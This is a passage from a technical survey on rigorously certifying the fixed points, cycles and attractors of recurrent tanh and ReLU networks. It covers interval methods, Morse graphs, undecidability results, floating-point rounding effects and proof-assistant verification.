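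The two-unit example shows how this can happen. Keep both weights at −1 and the second offset at 1, and let the first offset be c. With both units on, the solution is

((4 − 2c)/3, (4c − 2)/3),

and with only the second unit on it is (2c − 4, 2). For c slightly below 2, both are fixed points, and their first coordinates are close to zero on opposite sides. At c = 2 they meet on the border at (0, 2), and for c above 2 both are virtual. Eisenmann and colleagues call this a border-collision bifurcation.

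When two fixed points merge in a tanh network, I − J becomes singular, which is a sign that the calculation is delicate. Here the determinant of I − J is −0.75 in one region and 0.25 in the other for every value of c. Both systems are easy to solve accurately, so checking that the matrices are invertible doesn't detect the problem. If rounding flips both signs, the program loses two fixed points, and checking that the total is odd doesn't reveal the mistake.

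The published pseudocode for both SCYFI and the low-rank method compares the computed signs without error bounds. A proof needs an interval containing each coordinate of each solution, which verified solvers for linear systems can provide. The solution is certainly a fixed point if every interval lies strictly on the side that the pattern requires, and certainly virtual if any interval lies strictly on the wrong side. Otherwise, the program can repeat the calculation with more digits.

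Every floating-point weight is a whole number multiplied by a power of 2, so the program can solve the system in exact fractions and determine each coordinate's sign without error. This works even when a coordinate is exactly zero, as at c = 2, where computing more digits doesn't help. A solution with a zero coordinate is a fixed point if its other signs match the region's, because the equations of neighboring regions agree on their common border.

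The low-rank method also needs certified signs when it lists the regions, since one wrong sign at a crossing point could leave out a region that contains a fixed point. By the counting theorem, no region is missing if the program has found the maximum possible number of different regions and certified one state inside each. For a rank-2 network with 128 units and one threshold per unit, the maximum is 8,257. Certifying that many regions, and then the signs of one small linear system in each, would take little computing time and would prove that a list like the one with 17 fixed points is correct and complete.

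## From all fixed points to all attractors

A network can have attractors that are cycles or chaotic sets, and a complete list of fixed points leaves these out. In the two-unit network, half of all states converge to an attractor that is not on the list.

### The cycles of the two-unit network

Write h(x) = tanh(1.5x), so that F(x₁, x₂) = (h(x₂), h(x₁)). Applying F twice gives the map

F²(x₁, x₂) = (h(h(x₁)), h(h(x₂))),

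in which each coordinate depends only on itself. A state on a cycle of length 2 is a fixed point of F². Since h is increasing, h(x) > x implies h(h(x)) > h(x) > x, and the same holds with the signs reversed. Applying h twice therefore leaves only −a, 0 and a unchanged, where a ≈ 0.85856 as before.

F² thus has nine fixed points, one for each way of choosing two coordinates from −a, 0 and a. Three of them are the fixed points of F. The other six form three 2-cycles:

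- (a, −a) and (−a, a)
- (a, 0) and (0, a)
- (−a, 0) and (0, −a)

Two steps multiply a small displacement by about 0.155 in a coordinate near ±a and by 2.25 in a coordinate near 0. The first cycle therefore attracts nearby states, and the other two are saddles.

F² moves every positive coordinate toward a and every negative one toward −a. States with two positive coordinates therefore converge to (a, a), states with two negative coordinates converge to (−a, −a), and states with coordinates of opposite sign converge to the first cycle. This covers every state except those with a zero coordinate, so the network has exactly three attractors.

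### Conditions that exclude other attractors

For some networks, a theorem guarantees that the fixed points are the only attractors. The simplest condition is contraction, which makes every trajectory converge to the same fixed point. A tanh network is contracting if the absolute values of the weights in each row of W add up to less than 1.

In continuous time, symmetric weights also suffice. Take the network in the form du/dt = −u + W tanh(u) + b and write v = tanh(u). Let Φ(s) be the integral of artanh from 0 to s, and define the energy

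E = −½ vᵀWv − bᵀv + Σᵢ Φ(vᵢ).

If W is symmetric, the derivative of E with respect to vᵢ is uᵢ − (Wv)ᵢ − bᵢ, which equals −duᵢ/dt. The energy therefore changes at the rate

dE/dt = −Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ²)(duᵢ/dt)².

The energy's rate of change is negative unless the network is at a fixed point. A cycle would have to return to its starting energy, so no cycle exists. If the fixed points are isolated, every trajectory converges to one of them. The two-unit network has symmetric weights, so in continuous time its only attractors are ±(a, a), and the list of fixed points includes both.

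When all units update at once, symmetric weights still allow 2-cycles, as the two-unit network shows, but nothing longer. Let x, y and z be three successive states of a tanh network with symmetric W and constant b, and define an energy for pairs of states:

L(x, y) = −xᵀWy − bᵀ(x + y) + Σᵢ (Φ(xᵢ) + Φ(yᵢ)).

Because W is symmetric and Wy + b = artanh(z), one step changes this energy by

L(y, z) − L(x, y) = Σᵢ [Φ(zᵢ) − Φ(xᵢ) − Φ′(zᵢ)(zᵢ − xᵢ)].

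The function Φ is strictly convex, so its graph lies above each of its tangents, and every term in the sum is negative unless zᵢ = xᵢ. L therefore decreases until the state repeats after two steps. If F² has only isolated fixed points, every trajectory settles at a fixed point of F or on a 2-cycle.

For a symmetric network, a complete list of the fixed points of F² therefore includes every attractor. This applies to the Hopfield-like networks of Kubica and colleagues, which are symmetric. In their network with eight units and three patterns, the state a(1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to all three patterns, and the network maps it to its negative and back. This 2-cycle does not appear in the list of five fixed points. It is unstable, because perturbations in one direction grow by a factor of about 1.96 over two steps, but only a search on F² could show whether there is also an attracting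 cycle.

Without symmetry, longer cycles can occur. Changing the sign of one weight in the two-unit network makes the update map (−h(x₂), h(x₁)). The origin is now the only fixed point, and it repels in every direction. The four states (a, a), (−a, a), (−a, −a) and (a, −a) form a cycle that attracts every state whose coordinates are both nonzero. This cycle is the network's only attractor, so the complete list of its fixed points contains no attractor.

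When a network's weights are nonnegative, F also preserves order, meaning that if x is at most y in every coordinate, then F(x) is at most F(y) in every coordinate. Repeatedly applying F to the top corner of the cube, (1, …, 1), gives a decreasing sequence that converges to the largest fixed point, and starting from the bottom corner gives an increasing sequence that converges to the smallest. Every other trajectory stays between these. If the two sequences have the same limit, that fixed point attracts the whole cube.

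If the limits differ, order alone does not exclude cycles in discrete time. The original two-unit network has nonnegative weights, and its attracting cycle lies between the two limits ±(a, a). In continuous time, however, nonnegative weights between different units exclude attracting cycles. Suppose that a cycle of period T were attracting, and let p be a state on it. A trajectory that starts slightly above p, but high enough to be above a short piece of the cycle on both sides of p, approaches the cycle and stays above the trajectories that start on the piece. At every multiple of T, those trajectories are back where they started, so the first trajectory is above the whole piece. Since it approaches the cycle, some state of the cycle must also be above the whole piece. That state is not p, because any coordinate that is changing at p is higher on one side of p than at p itself. Following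 the cycle from p for some time s therefore leads to a different state above p, and since the flow preserves order, every further interval of length s leads to a state at least as high. The states reached in this way can never come back close to p, but repeated intervals of length s on a cycle must eventually lead back close to p, which is a contradiction.

### Searching for cycles of a given length

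A network that satisfies none of these conditions may have cycles of any length. The points of a cycle of length k are zeros of F^k(x) − x, where F^k is F applied k times, so branch and bound can list all cycles of length k just as it lists fixed points. For k = 2 in the two-unit network, each of the nine boxes from the earlier search contains exactly one zero. The three 2-cycles lie in the six boxes that the search for fixed points discarded.

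The list for k also includes the points of every shorter cycle whose length divides k, so a program has to separate those out. The sign rule still applies, because F^k also maps the cube into its interior. If J is now the Jacobian of F², det(I − J) is positive at five of the nine points and negative at the other four, so the signs add up to 1 as required.

The search becomes harder as k grows. If F stretches some distances by a factor of 1.5, F^k can stretch them by 1.5^k, and the boxes have to be correspondingly smaller. Treating all k states as unknowns, as in the proofs about pendulum controllers, keeps the intervals narrow but gives a system of kn equations. In a piecewise-linear network, a k-cycle can visit a different region at each step, so the number of cases is the number of regions raised to the power k. The cortical-neuron network in which SCYFI found a 39-state cycle has at most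 60,460 regions, which allows up to about 10¹⁸⁶ sequences of 39 regions.

The number of cycles can itself grow exponentially. Two ReLUs are enough to compute the tent map,

T(x) = 2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2^k straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1, and each piece contains one solution of T^k(x) = x. For k = 30 there are more than a billion solutions.

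Checking every cycle length up to some k doesn't exclude longer cycles or chaos. In the two-unit network with the changed sign, complete searches for k = 1, 2 and 3 find only the repelling origin, and the attractor first appears at k = 4.

### Covering the space with cells

Another method handles cycles of every length and chaotic sets at once. A program divides the state space into finitely many cells and uses interval arithmetic to enclose the image of each cell under F. It draws an arrow from each cell to every cell its enclosure touches. Every trajectory of the network follows the arrows, but some paths along the arrows may not correspond to any trajectory.

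Next, the program groups cells that can reach each other along the arrows. A group is recurrent if it contains at least one arrow, even one from a cell to itself. A trajectory that leaves a group can never return to it, so every trajectory eventually stays in one recurrent group. All attractors therefore lie in recurrent groups. The Morse graph consists of the recurrent groups and shows which can lead to which.

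For the two-unit network, the nine boxes from the earlier search are enough. Call the three intervals for each coordinate N = [−1, −0.4], Z = [−0.4, 0.4] and P = [0.4, 1]. The function h maps P into P and N into N, and it maps Z onto an interval that touches all three. The Morse graph has six groups:

| Recurrent group | Other groups it can lead to | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| P×P | none | the attracting point (a, a) |
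| N×N | none | the attracting point (−a, −a) |
| P×N and N×P | none | the attracting 2-cycle |
| P×Z and Z×P | P×P; P×N and N×P | the saddle cycle through (a, 0) |
| N×Z and Z×N | N×N; P×N and N×P | the saddle cycle through (−a, 0) |
| Z×Z | all the others | the repelling origin |

The program obtains the first two columns from the arrows alone. F maps each of the first three groups into itself, so each contains at least one attractor. After one step F also contracts there, by the same bound as in the earlier search, so each contains exactly one. The other three groups contain no attractor. On Z, h multiplies the distance from 0 by at least 1.34, so a coordinate in Z leaves Z after a few steps unless it is exactly 0. This completes a proof that the network has three attractors, without a separate search for cycles of any length.

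### The Conley index

An arrow from a cell to itself does not prove that any trajectory stays in that cell. The Conley index, a tool from algebraic topology, can often prove that one does.

The single unit x → h(x) on [−1, 1] shows how this works, with the two outer intervals N and P treated as an exit. The map sends the whole interval into itself and the exit into itself. Collapsing the exit to a single point joins the two ends of Z, so Z becomes a loop, and h wraps this loop once around itself. If every trajectory left Z, applying h enough times would send the whole loop to the collapsed point. A map that winds once around a loop cannot do this, however often it is repeated, so at least one trajectory stays in Z forever.

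In higher dimensions, the index describes how the map F acts on loops, closed surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts, leaving out any effect that disappears when F is applied repeatedly. A nontrivial index proves that the region contains an invariant set, meaning a nonempty set that F maps exactly onto itself, but a trivial index doesn't show whether the region contains one.

In *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025) used Morse graphs and Conley indices to study what can be learned about an unknown system from a neural network. They assume that the system has a continuous update map f, which sends a region X into its own interior. X can have any number of dimensions but must be a finite union of convex polytopes. A feedforward network G with piecewise-linear units approximates f to within an error ρ everywhere on X. The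 analyst chooses a level of detail, given by a finite list of invariant sets of f and the order in which trajectories can pass between them. They prove that if ρ is small enough, a Morse graph computed from G determines this description and the Conley index of each set.

The paper does not specify how small ρ has to be, and it acknowledges that the theorem "may appear to be a weak result" for this reason. The necessary accuracy depends on the boundaries between the regions that lead to different attractors, which can be extremely complicated. The paper contains no experiments and leaves efficient computation to future work.

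Finding the attractors of the network itself is easier, because the update map is known and ρ only has to cover rounding and the width of the interval enclosures. The computing time then depends mostly on the number of cells. With 100 intervals per coordinate, two units need 10,000 cells and six need 10¹². In a low-rank network, the reduced map z → Qᵀ tanh(Pz + b) also describes the cycles and other attractors, so the cells only have to cover the possible values of z, which avoids much of this growth.

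### What the cells hide

The size and placement of the cells determine what a Morse graph can distinguish. If the coordinates of the two-unit network are divided at −0.9 and 0.9 instead of −0.4 and 0.4, the middle square maps into itself and contains all three attractors, as well as the origin and both saddle cycles. Its Conley index is the same as for a single attracting fixed point. The interval [0.9, 1] maps to about [0.874, 0.905], which overlaps it slightly, so the outer cells also form recurrent groups even though no trajectory stays in them. The Morse graph again has six groups, but five are empty and the other does not separate the attractors.

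Gameiro and his coauthors call groups like these five spurious. Their Conley index is trivial, a sign that they may be empty, and smaller cells would remove them. The slower the network moves, the smaller the cells must be. In the earlier false positive, x → tanh(1.5x) − 0.13837, the state near 0.439 moves by only 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so any cell there wider than that has an arrow to itself.

The index can also be trivial when fixed points exist. With an offset of 0.13836 instead of 0.13837, the same unit has an attracting and a repelling fixed point about 0.0045 apart. If both lie in the same group, their contributions cancel and the index is trivial, as it is when there is no fixed point. Gameiro and colleagues give a similar example in which fixed points appear as a parameter θ passes 1. At θ = 1 the map has two fixed points, but arbitrarily close approximations can have one or three,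 so no error bound, however small, lets an analyst read the correct number from an approximation.

### A complete result for a tanh unit with a delay

Bartha and Garab, in *Necessary and sufficient condition for the global stability*, used cell graphs to settle the behavior of a family of small tanh networks. They studied a single unit whose next value depends on its latest two:

xₙ₊₁ = m xₙ − α tanh(xₙ₋₁).

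The state consists of the two latest values, so the update map is two-dimensional, and the origin is a fixed point. The origin is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to it and trajectories that start close to it stay close. It is then the only attractor. Bartha and Garab proved that the origin has this stability exactly when −1 ≤ m ≤ 1 and |m| − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1, except at the two points where α = 0 and m = ±1.

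A short calculation covers the part of this range where |m| + |α| < 1, because there the larger of the two absolute values shrinks to at most |m| + |α| times its size every two steps. A longer argument extends this to positive α up to 1/(1 + |m|). For the remaining values, up to α = 1, the proof needed a computer.

Changing the sign of every second value turns m into −m, so it is enough to consider m ≥ 0. Bartha and Garab first constructed a set inside the square [−4, 4]² that every trajectory enters. They then found a neighborhood of the origin in which every trajectory converges to the origin. The Jacobian was not enough for this step, because its eigenvalues reach magnitude 1 when α = 1. Finally, the program used cell graphs to prove that every trajectory in the first set eventually reaches this neighborhood. The calculations treated α and m as intervals, so each calculation covered a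 range of weights.

### Attractors created by a time step

Solving a continuous-time network on a computer replaces the differential equation with an update map, which can have attractors that the equation lacks. Euler's method with step ε turns the two-unit network dx/dt = −x + F(x) into

x → x + ε(F(x) − x).

For ε = 1 this map is F itself, so the attracting cycle between (a, −a) and (−a, a) can also be seen as an artifact of a large time step. A cycle that alternates between (c, −c) and (−c, c) for some c > 0 must satisfy tanh(1.5c) = (2 − ε)c/ε. This equation has a positive solution only for ε > 0.8, and the cycle becomes attracting at ε ≈ 0.864.

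Changing one sign makes the effect stronger. In continuous time, the sum of log cosh(1.5x₁) and log cosh(1.5x₂) decreases along every trajectory until the trajectory reaches the origin, so the origin is the only attractor. Under Euler's method, the origin becomes repelling once ε exceeds about 0.615, and at ε = 1 the only attractor is the 4-cycle. The fixed points are the same for every ε, so we can't detect this change from even a complete, certified list of them.

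In *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, Rychlik (2026) analyzed a similar artifact in a two-variable differential equation that does not come from a neural network. The equation has an attracting equilibrium at the origin, where one variable decays at rate 2 and the other at rate 30. Heun's method computes each step from the average of the rates of change at the current state and at a predicted next state. Each step multiplies a small displacement from the origin by 1 + s + s²/2, where s is the step size times the negative of the decay rate. At a step size of 0.1, the faster-decaying variable has s = −3 and a multiplier of 2.5, so the origin repels in the numerical solution although it attracts in the equation itself.

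Numerical solutions that start at (1, 1) settle into a cycle of four states instead. On the axis where the slow variable is zero, the fast variable follows

g(x) = 2.5x − 0.1x² − 0.02x³ − 0.0005x⁴

and repeats the values 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97. The product of the slopes of g at these values is about 0.46, and the slow variable shrinks by a factor of 0.82 at each step, so the cycle attracts nearby states.

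Rychlik claims a computer-assisted proof that every state in the square [0.78, 1.22]² reaches a small neighborhood of this cycle in seven steps and then stays there. The printed program, which follows a collection of boxes that grows to about 10,000, does not prove this theorem. It uses a neighborhood of radius 1.3, while the theorem gives a radius of 0.1. It also checks a box only at one end in one coordinate and at the midpoint in the other, so part of a box that passes may lie outside the neighborhood. Some trajectories also leave the neighborhood of radius 1.3, because it contains the state with slow variable 0 and fast variable about 8.31, which the map sends to the origin.

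A weaker result is easy to prove by hand. The function g maps the interval [3.7, 7.3] into itself, so a numerical solution that starts on the axis within this interval never approaches the origin, whereas the true solution decays to it.

### What no algorithm can decide

Listing the fixed points of a piecewise-linear network always takes finitely many steps. Listing its attractors has no such guarantee. A theorem from 2001 by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis, which Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, restates and extends to a common type of industrial controller, concerns networks of the form

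x → sat(Ax),

where sat replaces every coordinate above 1 with 1 and every coordinate below −1 with −1. This is a recurrent network without offsets whose activation function is a piecewise-linear relative of tanh. The theorem says that no algorithm can take an arbitrary matrix A of fractions and always decide correctly whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

An analyst can still list this network's fixed points by solving at most 3ⁿ linear systems, one for each way of placing the n units below, between or above the limits. But any procedure for deciding whether the origin attracts every trajectory, including one that keeps refining cells, must run forever or give a wrong answer on some networks. The difficulty remains even in low dimensions, because a version of the theorem, which Löfberg also restates, covers continuous piecewise-linear maps with three coordinates.

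Proofs of such results typically build a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever stops, so none can decide the corresponding question about such networks. According to *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon simulated a Turing machine by iterating a piecewise-linear map in only two dimensions.

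Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a related question. Given an update map on four numbers and two convex regions, does any trajectory that starts in the first region ever reach the second? The update map is itself a deep ReLU network with four units in each layer. The difficulty depends on the time limit:

- With no limit, the question is undecidable.
- If the limit is a number T written in ordinary digits, the question is NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time in all cases.
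- If the input has to grow in proportion to T, the question is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

The construction stores the machine's tape in the base-4 digits of two numbers, using only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function read them. Most starting states do not encode a tape, so a fourth number records whether the network has ever read an invalid digit. For tanh networks with six units per layer, Bournez and colleagues proved that a version of the question with a margin for error is NP-complete when the input grows with T. They leave open the case where the limit is written in ordinary digits.

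Depth can make even the fixed points hard to find. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deep ReLU network N with four units per layer outputs 0 for some number x between 0 and 1. The fixed points of x → x + N(x) are the zeros of N, so deciding whether such a map has a fixed point in [0, 1] is NP-hard, even though its state is a single number. The difficulty comes from the many layers, which can divide the interval into exponentially many pieces on which N is linear. With one unit per layer, deciding whether N has a zero in the interval takes polynomial time. The complexity for two or three units per layer remains an open question.

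These are worst-case theorems about constructed weights. An analyst can still find all the attractors of some particular networks, as the proofs for the two-unit network and the delayed tanh unit show. The construction in *Iterated Narrow Networks* also depends on expansion, since moving the tape by one position multiplies a number by 4. The paper says that the question with a time limit should become easier for networks that never increase distances, and it lists trained networks among the open problems.

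## The proved network and the network that runs

Each certificate in the earlier sections concerns the update map F, which is the network's formula with the stored weights and one constant input, evaluated in exact real arithmetic. A computer that runs the network rounds at almost every operation, so it applies a slightly different map. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that, for classifiers, a verifier can correctly bound the output of the exact network and still fail to bound the output of the program that runs it. Similarly, a certificate can be correct about the fixed points of F and wrong about those of the map the computer applies.

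### Rounding, tanh and the order of addition

The IEEE 754 standard, which almost all processors follow, fixes the rounded result of every addition, multiplication, division and square root. It mostly leaves functions such as tanh and exp to software libraries. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for writing neural networks and proofs about them, points out that two computers can both follow the standard and still return different values for such functions. One reason is that the exact value may lie almost halfway between two floating-point numbers, and deciding which is closer can take far more digits than the format has.

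Rounding can also destroy properties that a proof needs. The hand proof for the two-unit network relied on tanh being increasing. SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), is increasing too, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases as x grows.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the precision and the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order on each run.

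Such a difference can change the number of fixed points. Suppose a unit follows x → tanh(1.5x + b) and the program computes b as (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic b is 1 and the unit has one fixed point, but in single precision 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so b is 0 and the unit has three fixed points.

Szász and colleagues hid switches of this kind in networks to make them behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch. However, for one of their attacks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a pretrained network, left it unaltered, and searched for inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about it.

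### Fixed points created by rounding

A state is a fixed point of the program if the exact map moves it by less than half the gap to the next storable number, because rounding then moves it back. For example, the single unit x → tanh(1.5x) has three fixed points when computed exactly, but seven when every new state is rounded to one decimal place: 0, ±0.1, ±0.8 and ±0.9.

Rounding is especially likely to create false fixed points where the state moves slowly. The false positive of the speed search, x → tanh(1.5x) − 0.13837, has no positive fixed point, but near 0.439 the state moves by only 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per step. In half precision, a 16-bit format, neighboring numbers there are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart. If the program rounds only the final result of each step to half precision, about 95 neighboring numbers around 0.439 become fixed points. A run that starts at 0.6 then stops near 0.45, while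 the exact unit continues past this region and ends at −1.058. In single precision, the gaps between numbers are small enough for the state to continue past it too.

A program also has only finitely many states, at most 2³²ⁿ for n units in single precision. If it is deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. Strictly speaking, no such program is chaotic, although the cycle may be far too long to observe. If the order of addition varies between steps, the same state can lead to different next states, and this argument no longer applies.

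In very small cases, an analyst can list the program's own fixed points by checking every state. Two units in half precision have about 4.3 billion states, few enough to check one by one. In single precision they have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and checking them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

### How closely the program follows an attracting fixed point

Near an attracting fixed point x*, a simple bound connects the exact map to the program. Suppose that, for every state within distance r of x*, the exact map reduces the distance to x* by at least a factor c < 1, and that the program's result differs from the exact one by at most e. If dₖ is the distance between the computed state and x* after k steps, then

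dₖ₊₁ ≤ c dₖ + e.

Applying this repeatedly gives

dₖ ≤ cᵏ d₀ + e/(1 − c).

The first term shrinks to zero, so the computed state ends up within about e/(1 − c) of x*. The bound applies only while the state stays within r of x*. If e/(1 − c) ≤ r, any state that starts within r of x* stays there, because cr + e ≤ r.

In the two-unit network, c is about 0.458 on the square [0.8, 0.9]². Suppose the program's tanh is accurate to one unit in the last binary digit. When the error from rounding 1.5x is included, the computed state ends up within about 0.0012 of (a, a) in half precision, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. The bound also holds for the unit that rounds to one decimal place, where e is 0.05 and c is 0.511 for states within 0.103 of a. That unit's state must end up within about 0.102 of a ≈ 0.859, and both 0.8 and 0.9 are within that distance.

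In larger networks, most of the error usually comes from the sums. If u is the largest relative error of one rounding, the computed sum of n products is off by at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values. This holds for every order of addition, so it covers hardware that changes the order, as long as no intermediate result overflows or has lower precision. For 1,000 tanh units whose weights have absolute row sums of 40, the bound is about 0.0024 in single precision and 4 × 10⁻¹² in double precision. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, the bound is about 6, which is larger than the exact answer of 1, and adding from left to right does give 0.

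George and colleagues similarly prove error bounds for a whole calculation by combining lemmas for its individual operations. Each lemma bounds the error in an operation's output, given bounds on the errors in its inputs. For a recurrent network, this method would give e for a single step, and the contraction bound would extend it to any number of steps.

Near a saddle or a repelling point, errors grow instead. In the two-unit network, a deviation of 10⁻¹⁶ from the origin along (1, 1) grows to 0.4 in about 90 steps. A certificate for an unstable fixed point is therefore correct about the exact map, but it does not imply that the program can stay near that point.

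### Certifying a range of weights or inputs

The Krawczyk test can use intervals for the weights, as Bartha and Garab's calculations for the delayed tanh unit do, and so cover every network whose weights lie in those intervals.

Let each of the two weights in the two-unit network lie anywhere in [1.49, 1.51]. The Krawczyk test on X = [0.8, 0.9]² uses the same midpoint m = (0.85, 0.85) and the same approximate inverse Y as before. The residual at m is now an interval, [−0.00742, −0.00284], in each coordinate, so m − Y G(m) lies in [0.8547, 0.8625]². The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian of G lie in [−0.4668, −0.3462], and the largest absolute values in each row of I − Y G'(X) add up to about 0.107. The last term of K(X) therefore adds at most 0.0054 in either direction, which gives

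K(X) ≈ [0.849, 0.868]².

K(X) lies in the interior of X, so every network in the family has exactly one fixed point in [0.8, 0.9]². Applying the operator to K(X) narrows the enclosure to about [0.854, 0.863]². The true fixed points have coordinates between about 0.8548 and 0.8622.

The nine-box proof of completeness also works for the whole family. At a fixed point in one of the side boxes, the coordinate in [−0.4, 0.4] would need an absolute value of at least 0.534, so these boxes contain no fixed points. The row sums in the Krawczyk test on the center box rise to about 0.889, still below 1. In the corner box with two positive coordinates, every fixed point lies in [0.534, 0.907]², which F maps into itself, with Jacobian entries of at most 0.85. The same argument applies to the opposite corner box by symmetry, and the other two corner boxes contain no fixed points for any positive weights.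 Every network in the family therefore has exactly three fixed points.

This is useful for quantization, which rounds weights to a coarse grid to save memory. If the grid spacing is 0.02, rounding 1.5 to the nearest grid value gives a weight in [1.49, 1.51], so the certificate covers the quantized network wherever the grid starts. The fixed point in X also changes continuously with the weights, so the original and quantized fixed points correspond.

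For large networks, such a certificate may allow only tiny changes. In the earlier example of a 1,000-unit random network, with a row sum of 100 for the inverse Jacobian, the worst-case bounds allow each weight to change by only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Converting a typical weight of 0.05 from double to single precision can change it by 2 × 10⁻⁹. For a network of this size, certifying the quantized network directly is better, since its weights are also exact numbers.

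Small changes to a constant input work the same way, because the input only changes the offsets. If the weights are 1.5 and each unit has an offset anywhere in [−0.01, 0.01], the Krawczyk test again gives about [0.849, 0.868]². This covers every constant input that produces offsets in that range, but not an input that changes from step to step, because then there may be no state that stays fixed.

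The error bound can still help when the input changes. Over X, an offset of at most 0.01 changes the result of one step by at most 0.0031. If we treat this change as the error e, the bound shows that a state starting close enough to (a, a) ends up within about 0.006 of it, however the offsets vary within their range.

### What the proof relies on

Much of the software in a computer-assisted proof can be wrong without making the result false. This is true of the approximate inverse Y, the search for candidates, Newton's method and the rule that chooses where branch and bound cuts a box. However, the code that carries out the interval tests and the record of which boxes remain must be correct. If the program loses a box, it can omit a fixed point from a list it reports as complete.

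The interval library must round outward and return proven enclosures of tanh and exp. The compiler must also preserve the expected arithmetic. George and colleagues list ways in which compiled code can depart from it, such as reordering operations, merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding, or replacing very small numbers with zero. Moving an operation past an instruction that changes the rounding direction would break the outward rounding. The processor must also follow its specification, an assumption that Rump states explicitly.

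Studies in this field use several interval libraries. Kuehn and Queirolo used Intlab, and Kubica and colleagues' solver uses C-XSC, a C++ library. The Julia package RadiiPolynomial provides the norm-based test and uses another package, IntervalArithmetic, for its intervals.

In *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, Hénot and Takayasu (2026) use RadiiPolynomial to certify an equilibrium of the Shimizu–Morioka system, a three-variable differential equation with a chaotic attractor. One of the system's parameters, 9/20, has no exact binary form, so they enter it as `interval(9)/interval(20)`. The library marks a result "NG", for "not guaranteed", if the calculation mixes intervals with an ordinary number that the programmer has not declared exact. The proof places the true equilibrium within 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the computed one.

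The same distinction matters for recurrent networks. A stored weight is an exact number, so it can be declared exact. A weight copied from a table as 0.45 needs an interval, because the nearest number the computer can store is not exactly 0.45.

### Checking the proof with a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean reduces what an analyst has to trust. A small program, the kernel, checks every logical step, so errors in the software that produced the proof do not matter. The kernel cannot check Lean's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because external code carries it out. George and colleagues therefore built an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean. They proved that the model's basic operations give the same result as real-number arithmetic followed by rounding, provided that no value overflows or is undefined.

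TorchLean uses its own fixed implementations of tanh and exp in the 32-bit model. It can get rigorous bounds for these functions from Arb, an external interval library that Lean's kernel does not check. The proof also does not cover calculations on graphics processors. A theorem about a deployed network must assume that the hardware matches the 32-bit model, including the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

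The exact model is very slow. One stage of a controller-design task took about 1,212 seconds with it and about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks. For a standard set of 30 verification problems on image classifiers, George and colleagues used Lean's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic instead. Their best method inside Lean solved six of them, but these results depend on the 64-bit arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot check.

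Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026), in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, combined a neural network's output with an interval calculation and Lean. They trained neural networks to find the shape of a traveling water wave, converted the result into a sum of cosines with frequencies up to 150, and refined it with Newton's method. They then fixed the coefficients as exact fractions, and the rest of the proof is about this cosine sum, not the neural network.

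The residual of the wave equation was at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at sampled points. An interval calculation with Arb, which took almost three hours, proved that it is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere. Lean takes this bound and a lower bound on a denominator as assumptions and checks only what follows from them, so a mistake in the interval code could still make the final theorem false.

The theorem also proves only that the residual is small, not that a true wave exists nearby. Shavit and colleagues note that proving existence would require bounds on the inverse of the linearized equation and on the nonlinear remainder, as the norm-based test does.

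The water-wave proof does not concern a recurrent network, and TorchLean contains no interval certificate for a recurrent fixed point. TorchLean does include a theorem about Hopfield networks whose units take only the values −1 and 1. The proof uses an energy argument to show that such a network reaches a fixed point after finitely many steps if its weights are symmetric, no unit feeds back on itself, and the units update one at a time.

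Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, had already proved a similar result in Lean, as part of a project with about 16,000 lines of new code. The work showed that the order of updates must be fair, since a unit that is never updated might never settle. Textbook statements omit this condition. The theorems hold for every network of this type, but they don't give the location or number of a particular network's fixed points.

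Borisevich's local certificates for equilibrium networks, which Lean has also checked, come closest to what is needed for a trained tanh network. Rump lists Brouwer's theorem among the results already proved with proof assistants, so the theory behind the Krawczyk test is not an obstacle. For a single fixed point, Lean would need to check only one box, one approximate inverse and the resulting inequalities.

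A completeness proof is longer because it must account for every box. George and colleagues describe a suitable format for branch-and-bound certificates, in which an external solver records the final boxes and the bounds for each. The checker then confirms that the boxes cover the region and that every bound is correct, without repeating the search. Checking time is proportional to the number of boxes. The two-unit network needs nine boxes. Kubica and colleagues' search on 12 units made 246 million cuts and would leave about as many boxes to check.
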